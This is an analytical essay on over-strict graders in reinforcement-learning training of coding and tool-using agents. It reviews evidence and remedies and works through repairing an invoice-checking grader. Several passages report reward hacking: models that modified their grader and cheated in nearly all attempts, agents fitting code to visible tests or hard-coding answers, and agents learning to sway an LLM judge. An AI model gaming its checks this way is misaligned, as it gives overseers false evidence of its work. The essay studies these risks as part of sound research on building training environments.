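Models can learn to work around a grader that rejects correct answers. The Qwen model that answered in Chinese is the most striking example, but its grader was deliberately built to reject English. Gupta and Joshi mention a more ordinary case, in which models learned to put their answers in a LaTeX box because Math-Verify checked for one. That adaptation is harmless, and many developers ask for it anyway.

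In Xu and colleagues' training runs, where nobody had designed the grader's errors, wrong rejections remained common at every step and averaged about 20% of all attempts. They should have become rare if the models had quickly settled on the formats that Prime Verifier accepts. After 12 passes through the problems, 46.7% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 50.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced at least one wrong rejection.

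Xu and colleagues suggest that these last figures rose because the models explored more varied formats. That may be true, but a running total of affected problems can only rise. The steady 20% is better evidence, and it suggests that the models did not narrow their formats rapidly. They may still have narrowed them somewhat. As a model gets more answers right, the grader has more correct answers to reject, so if the number of wrong rejections stays the same, the model is producing accepted formats more often.

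Mathematics may also be a poor place to look for this effect. A rule-based grader can accept a fraction for one problem and reject it for another, depending on how the reference answer is written, so there is no single style for the model to adopt. Graders written by the same author may be more consistent. The accuracy figures in these experiments can't show whether an over-strict grader narrows an agent's choices. Testing this would require tracking which files the agent edits or which tools it uses, and checking whether those choices narrow more under an over-strict grader than under a sound one.

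### Attempts spent on groups that all fail

Xu and colleagues also provide the direct evidence on wasted computing time. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every answer wrong in 50% of groups, compared with 35% when language models rechecked the answers. The 15-point difference implies that about three in ten of the groups that seemed to contain no correct answer did contain one. If all groups take about the same time, false negatives wasted roughly 15% of the computing time spent on generating answers at that stage. The difference between the two rates became smaller later in training.

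This figure is for difficult problems and a grader that accepts most correct answers. The share could be much higher for model-written graders of agent tasks if graders that reject every solution stay in the training set. Each wasted attempt also uses more compute, because an agent may take dozens of steps before the grader runs. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 100 turns per attempt.

The mastery figures from that study don't measure how informative each task's group of attempts is. A task that the model solves in seven out of eight attempts isn't mastered, but its group is highly informative. The lower mastery on rejected tasks could therefore come from groups in which every attempt failed, groups in which nearly every attempt passed, or both. Only the groups in which every attempt failed waste the attempts completely.

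### Exploits where honest work can't pass

The evidence that unsolvable tasks encourage cheating is indirect. It comes mainly from the experiments in which models could change their grader. Those models cheated most readily when honest rewards were scarce. In the worst case Gupta and Joshi report, a small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. In another study, only two of eight models learned to cheat when they had no examples of cheating to learn from. So a shortage of honest rewards seems to increase the risk of cheating but doesn't make it inevitable.

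These experiments gave the models a way to change their own evaluation. A model trained with an over-strict grader may have no such opportunity, or only one that is hard to find. The missing experiment would vary the share of tasks with no honest solution, keep the opportunities to cheat unchanged, and measure how often the model cheats on tasks it could have solved.

Liu and colleagues' experiment is poorly suited to testing whether strict tests lead a model to cheat, although some of the rejected tasks probably had no realistic honest solution. They trained both copies of the model, one on curated tasks and one on rejected tasks, in sandboxes that blocked the network and removed the projects' later history. This closed off the routes that agents had used most often to find the official fix. About half of the rejected tasks also had loose tests, so if the copy trained on them had cheated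 more, it would have been hard to tell whether strict tests had led it to cheat or loose tests had allowed it to.

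## What builders do to make graders accept valid alternatives

Teams that build training environments already try to prevent over-strict grading, although training experiments haven't isolated how much harm it does. Some teams test or repair the grader. Others change the instruction, show the agent the tests, let a language model make the final decision, or drop tasks that no attempt passes. They mostly report results for a whole pipeline, so it's hard to tell how much each remedy contributed.

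### Testing the grader on valid variants

A reference solution may happen to satisfy an over-strict check, so builders can look for such checks by testing the grader on other correct solutions. These have to be certainly correct, and different enough from the reference that a faulty check would reject them.

Peng and colleagues leave this to the agent that writes the grader. Their prompt requires four steps for every check:

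1. Draft: the agent writes a check based on the task description.
2. Attack: it simulates a lazy student who hands in an empty file, wrong data or a hard-coded dummy. If any of these would pass, the check is too weak.
3. Refine: it simulates an expert who solves the task in a different way. If the expert would fail, the check is too strict.
4. Finalize: it writes the version that survives both.

The routine adds only some text to each check. On the invoice task, the third step would expose the fixed row order if the agent simulated an expert who sorts by invoice number. An agent that assumes such lists start with the oldest debt won't simulate one. The agent may also only reason about what an expert would do, without running the expert's solution.

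To test whether the finished graders were useful, Peng and colleagues had a small model attempt each of 602 tasks twice. They counted the share of checks that each attempt passed and, when the shares differed, trained the model to prefer the better attempt. The model improved on two versions of Terminal-Bench. This is encouraging, but ranking two attempts is easier than correctly passing or failing one. If both attempts fail the same unjustified check, the remaining checks can still rank them. The gain also reflects the whole pipeline, not just the four steps.

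For mathematics, a program can produce the variants. Xin's audit used rewrites that are guaranteed to keep an answer's meaning, so every rejection is an error and nobody has to judge it. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four graders, using five machines without graphics processors. The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the valid variants they were claimed to handle.

The audit also shows what kind of repair a grader needs. One of the four graders returned no verdict on 12.7% of the valid variants but accepted all the others, so it needs a better parser, and a looser comparison wouldn't help. Its comparison was already too loose, which the audit found only because Xin also tested rewrites that change the meaning, such as adding 1 to the answer. The grader allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000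 and accepted every one when the right answer was 10,000 or more.

Rewrites of this kind mostly change the surface of an answer, so they are of limited use for agent tasks. In VerifierBench, GPT-6 Astra's graders passed cosmetic variants about as often as reference solutions, but they passed genuinely different solutions much less often. A builder who tests only cosmetic variants would miss many unjustified checks.

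Liu and colleagues had a model write alternative patches that were meant to be correct, then ran them through the training scorer. This can catch a test that demands one particular implementation, but it requires an agent session and a working container for every task. If the model's patch is wrong and a builder relaxes the test to accept it, the test will pass incorrect code. Liu and colleagues discarded the 3,143 tasks whose tests failed this check, so their audit doesn't show how well a model can repair an over-strict test.

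### Tracing every condition to the task

Yin and colleagues propose that a grader's author first take each condition a submission must meet to pass and look for the part of the instruction, tool definitions or environment rules that requires it. The author then derives two kinds of test submissions from those requirements. One kind changes something the task leaves open, such as which file a patch edits or whether a call spells out a default value. The other kind breaks a single requirement.

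Listing a grader's conditions and naming the rule behind each one addresses the main weakness of the self-tests in VerifierBench, which shared the grader's assumptions. Having to name the rule exposes conditions that only seem sensible, such as a ban on changes to `__init__.py`. The list is easy to leave incomplete, though, because some conditions don't look like checks. In the invoice grader, the line that opens `overdue_invoices.csv` requires that file name without any `assert`. GPT-5.6 Sol's grader for the restaurant cancellations required a particular data format by trying to parse the text.

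Tracing could also remove a check that the task needs. For example, an author who reads only the instruction might delete a condition that a note in the environment's files requires. A model might also produce a far-fetched justification for a bad check. In some cases, like that of the old Django helper, the task materials don't settle whether a check is justified.

Yin and colleagues say they haven't tested whether tracing works. Their two other suggestions are also untested: grader authors should reserve part of their execution budget for testing the finished grader, and treat a test that couldn't run as unresolved rather than as a failed requirement.

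Liu and colleagues came closest to a trial when they strengthened loose tests. Besides requiring a basis for every new check, their prompt banned checks tied to private helper functions, the number of times a function is called, internal constants or the reference solution's wording. Training on the strengthened tests gave better results than training on the loose ones, so these rules at least didn't stop the model from writing useful checks.

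It is less clear whether the rules kept the new tests from being too strict. Liu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on the reference solution and the unrepaired program. For 20 tasks, they later also ran them on a shortcut that the old tests had passed. None of these is a correct patch that differs from the reference, which is needed to reveal an unjustified check.

### Rewriting the instruction

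Sometimes the test is fair and the instruction leaves something out. Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite the issue for 1,233 such tasks, about 16% of the 7,500 they kept. The model had to follow these rules:

- It could change only the issue, and had to preserve the original tone and any example code.
- It had to describe what the program should do, not how to do it.
- It couldn't name private helper functions or file locations that came from the reference solution.

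Liu and colleagues dropped a task if the rewrite left out original content that it claimed to reproduce, which happened only twice.

The model had to check the tests before it looked at the issue. If it had first asked whether the issue mentions everything the tests demand, it could have "repaired" the walinuxagent task by adding to the issue that `usage()` must return a string. Rewriting issues this way would make any over-strict test look fair.

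Rewriting the issue takes little work because the tests, the environment and the reference solution stay the same. The main new risk is that the rewritten issue gives away part of the solution. If it spells out an overlooked case, the agent can learn where to look, even if the issue names no function. No second model reviewed these rewrites, so the only safeguards were the rules in the prompt and the check for missing content.

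The training comparison between curated and rejected tasks doesn't isolate the benefit of rewriting, because the curated set also excluded loose tests, over-strict tests and inadequate reference solutions. The two sets also overlapped in quality, because R2E-Gym had too few rejected tasks to match the curated set, and Liu and colleagues made up the difference with 657 tasks that had passed the audit, in their original wording. A direct test would train one model on the 1,233 original issues and another on the rewritten versions, similar to the comparison they ran for the strengthened tests.

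### Showing the agent the tests

An agent that has read its grader is unlikely to fail because of a requirement it didn't know about. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) describes a pipeline that invents whole software projects. One model proposes a project and divides it into tasks, and an agent sets up files with empty functions. Another agent then writes the tests while the functions are still empty.

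These tests can't overfit to a reference solution, since none exists yet. They were strict because Zhu and colleagues told the agent to make them as strict as possible to keep out faulty implementations, even if this made the tasks harder. The tests then allowed so little deviation that they thought they had to give the implementing agent the test code. The implementing agent first had to work from the task description and was encouraged to write its own checks. Afterwards, the pipeline restored the original tests before running them, so editing them didn't help the agent.

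Showing the model the tests takes almost no effort and can remove the guesswork about names, paths and formats. Training then rewards the model for reading the tests and using the names it finds there, which is a useful habit for a programmer. When a hidden test requires a helper called `get_annotation`, training instead rewards the model for happening to choose that name.

An agent that can see the tests may write its solution to fit them. Restoring the test files prevents tampering, but a function that returns stored answers for the tested inputs will still pass. Showing the tests also makes wrong expected values more harmful. If a test expects [1, 1] where the right answer is [1], an agent that can't see the test will probably fail it, while one that can may learn to return the wrong answer.

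For the same reason, I would not put much weight on the claim by Zhu and colleagues that tests and implementations verify each other because a mistake in either one makes the tests fail. That holds only if the agent doesn't adapt its code to a faulty test, which is easy to do when it can see the test. It would be safer to show the agent the tests that specify names and formats, and hold back others that use new inputs.

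Training on 704 recorded attempts from this pipeline raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 1.8% to 17.0%. The same model trained on about 3,300 attempts from R2E-Gym scored 19.0%. Strict, visible tests can therefore produce useful training data, but this comparison doesn't show that they are better than hidden tests, because the two models also differ in their tasks and training data.

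### Letting a model weigh the evidence

Wang and colleagues use code to compare the database before and after the attempt, but GPT-5 makes the final decision. It reads the code's report and a record of what the agent did, then classifies the outcome as a completed task, a partly completed task, an agent error or a fault in the environment. The reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise.

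This flexibility should help when the right response is to change nothing, as with the delivery address that is already on file. A judge that can see the agent look up the address and find it correct has the information to overrule code that checks for a change. It helps less when the environment is broken, because an attempt still earns 0 if the judge attributes its failure to the environment.

Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with this method, with the code alone and with a judge that saw only the record of the attempt. The table gives the scores on BFCLv3, a test of tool calling, and on τ²-bench, in percent:

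| Test and model size | Before training | Judge alone | Code alone | Judge with code's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, 4B | 54.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3, 8B | 53.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3, 14B | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench, 4B | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench, 8B | 26.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench, 14B | 36.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

The combined method won every comparison, usually by a wide margin. This is the most direct training evidence for any of these remedies, but it doesn't show that fewer false negatives caused the gain. The judge may also have caught wrong work that the code passed. The combined method also gave 0.1 for partial success, where the code alone gave only 1 or 0, and this lets a model learn from groups in which no attempt fully succeeds.

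The judge cost about $1.80 per training step to grade up to 1,024 attempts, so judging for the longest run allowed, 96 steps, would cost about $170.

A builder who uses a model as the judge gives up a fixed rule. Wang and colleagues had three other models judge 100 attempts five times each, using the same method. The verdict flipped in 9.2% of cases for GPT-5.1, 18.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% for an open Qwen model. The models mostly agreed with each other, but models can agree on a wrong verdict. An agent in training may also learn to describe its work in ways that persuade the judge, which can't happen when the grader only compares databases.

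### Keeping only tasks that some attempt passes

Builders can also leave the graders unchanged and drop the tasks that no attempt passes. Liu and colleagues did this to get a small set of solvable tasks for testing their training software, keeping 160 tasks from R2E-Gym that their model had passed at least once in four attempts. In the longer run on R2E-Gym, they dropped a task once the model had failed all eight attempts in three successive groups.

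Both rules remove a grader that rejects everything, but they can easily miss one that rejects only some correct solutions. Suppose a model solves a task 60% of the time and the grader passes half of its correct solutions. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of passing, so the task has a 76% chance of getting through the four-attempt filter and will almost certainly produce a pass within 24 attempts. The grader stays in the training set, and training continues to push the model toward the solutions the grader accepts.

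The filter is more likely to keep a grader whose unjustified checks match the way the model making the attempts usually solves the task, because more of that model's attempts pass. It can also keep a grader that rejects every honest solution, if one attempt passed by cheating.

Retiring failed and mastered tasks mainly makes training more efficient. Early in one of Liu and colleagues' runs, 35.0% of attempts belonged to groups in which every attempt failed, and another 16.6% to groups in which every attempt passed. In a similar run, retiring such tasks reduced the combined share from 49.4% in the first 100 updates to 19.6% in updates 401 to 500. But the model didn't become more accurate. Average scores on SWE-bench Verified were 53.2% with the rule for failed tasks and 53.9% without it, a difference well within the usual variation between runs.

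The filter also discards tasks that are merely difficult. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, between 23.7% and 28.2% of the tasks never produced a success, which they took as evidence that the tasks were challenging. But two models that reviewed a sample of 100 environments judged that faults in the environment blocked 11.5% and 14.0% of the tasks. Some of the unsolved tasks were therefore probably impossible, and counting attempts can't separate these from the hard ones.

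*Agent-World* (2026) describes a pipeline that avoids some impossible tasks by working backwards. It samples a sequence of tool calls, runs it, and then has a model write the final task and the expected answer from the results. This ensures that at least one route to the answer exists, which is all a passing reference solution would establish. A grader written from that one route can still reject other valid routes.

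### When strict tests are justified

Making a grader more tolerant risks letting through work that a user would reject. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang et al., 2026) measures how often working code still breaks a project's rules. It builds 303 repair tasks around requirements taken from programmers' code review comments. The agent can read the requirement, and each task has one set of tests for the bug and another for the requirement.

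One of the review comments concerned Pydantic, a library for checking data. A programmer had added a feature by changing a public data format. The feature worked, so a test of it alone would have passed, but the change would have broken other people's programs. The reviewer suggested adding an optional parameter instead.

Four language models produced 644 repairs that passed the tests for the bug, and 221 of these (34%) failed the tests for the additional requirement. A grader that checked only whether the bug was gone would have rewarded all 644. The stricter tests were justified in principle because the models had been told about the requirements.

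Some of them may still go beyond what the task states. In one task, a program must raise an error when it can't export a type of data, and the error message must name the type. The test for the second requirement is:

```python
with pytest.raises(NotImplementedError, match="complex128"):
    df.to_stata("/tmp/test.dta", version=117)
```

The test can fairly check for `complex128` in the message, because the requirement mentions it. But the test also requires a `NotImplementedError`, which appears in neither the issue nor the requirement as quoted in the paper. A repair that raised a `TypeError` with the same message would fail, and that would be a false negative unless the project's conventions call for a `NotImplementedError`.

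He et al. validate each task with two repairs. One fixes the bug but breaks the requirement, and must pass the first set of tests and fail the additional test. The other fixes the bug and meets the requirement, and must pass all the tests. This proves that the additional test can reject a repair that breaks the requirement and that a solution exists, but not that the test accepts other repairs that meet the requirement. Some of the 221 failures may therefore be false negatives. Validating each task with a second compliant repair, written differently, would help find such cases.

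### Repairing the invoice grader

The invoice grader can be repaired one condition at a time, with the same submissions rerun after every change. Six of the ten submissions are valid:

- the reference solution's file;
- the same table saved as `overdue.csv`;
- the same table sorted by invoice number;
- the same table with amounts such as `1250.0`;
- a table with all three of these differences;
- the reference table with a byte-order mark, an invisible character that some spreadsheet programs put at the start of a file.

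The other four are invalid. One omits invoice 1063, one gives the first amount as 1250.10 instead of 1250.00, and one puts the header on the last line. In the fourth, the agent hedged on whether an invoice due on 1 March counts as overdue by submitting two files with different lists, only one of them right.

The original grader passes only the reference file and fails all four invalid submissions. The first repair removes the fixed file name:

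```python
files = list(Path("/app/output").glob("*.csv"))
assert any(read_rows(f) == expected for f in files)
```

Now `overdue.csv` passes, but so does the pair of lists, because one of them matches. The instruction calls for a single CSV file, so the grader should require exactly one.

The next repair concerns row order. Sorting both tables before comparing them lets the third submission pass:

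```python
assert sorted(rows) == sorted(expected)
```

This sorts the header along with the data, so the file with its header on the last line passes too. The grader has to check the first line separately and sort only the rest.

For the amounts, a builder might convert them to numbers and allow a small relative error:

```python
math.isclose(float(amount), float(expected_amount), rel_tol=1e-4)
```

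If the grader still compares everything else exactly, two more valid submissions pass, including the one with all three differences. But 1250.10 is within 0.01% of 1250.00, so the wrong amount also passes, for the same reason that Xin's grader accepted 10,001. Python's `Decimal` type compares the amounts exactly and still treats 1250.0 and 1250.00 as equal.

The file with the byte-order mark still fails because Python reads the mark as part of the word "invoice". Opening the file with the encoding `utf-8-sig` removes it. The finished grader also skips blank lines:

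```python
import csv
from decimal import Decimal
from pathlib import Path

EXPECTED = [
    ("1017", "Brandt and Co", Decimal("80.50")),
    ("1042", "Harlow Ltd", Decimal("1250.00")),
    ("1063", "Osei Foods", Decimal("312.00")),
]

def test_overdue_invoices():
    files = list(Path("/app/output").glob("*.csv"))
    assert len(files) == 1
    with open(files[0], encoding="utf-8-sig") as f:
        rows = [row for row in csv.reader(f) if row]
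    assert rows[0] == ["invoice", "customer", "amount"]
    found = [(number, customer, Decimal(amount))
             for number, customer, amount in rows[1:]]
    assert sorted(found) == EXPECTED
```

These are the results after each change:

| Change | Valid submissions passed | Invalid submissions failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original grader | 1 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Accept any matching CSV file | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
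| Require exactly one CSV file | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Sort all lines | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Check the header, sort the rest | 3 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Allow amounts to differ by 0.01% | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Compare amounts exactly as numbers | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Ignore the byte-order mark | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

The first version of each of the three main repairs made the grader accept an invalid submission. A builder who reran only the valid submissions would have seen the acceptance rate rise after each repair and kept all three faulty versions.

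Two conditions in the finished grader remain debatable. It finds only files whose names end in `.csv`, so a correct table saved as `overdue.txt` fails. It also fails an agent that leaves a second CSV file in the folder, even a harmless working copy. It's easier to change the instruction than the grader. Adding a sentence that says the folder must contain exactly one file ending in `.csv` tells the agent about both requirements without revealing which invoices are overdue.
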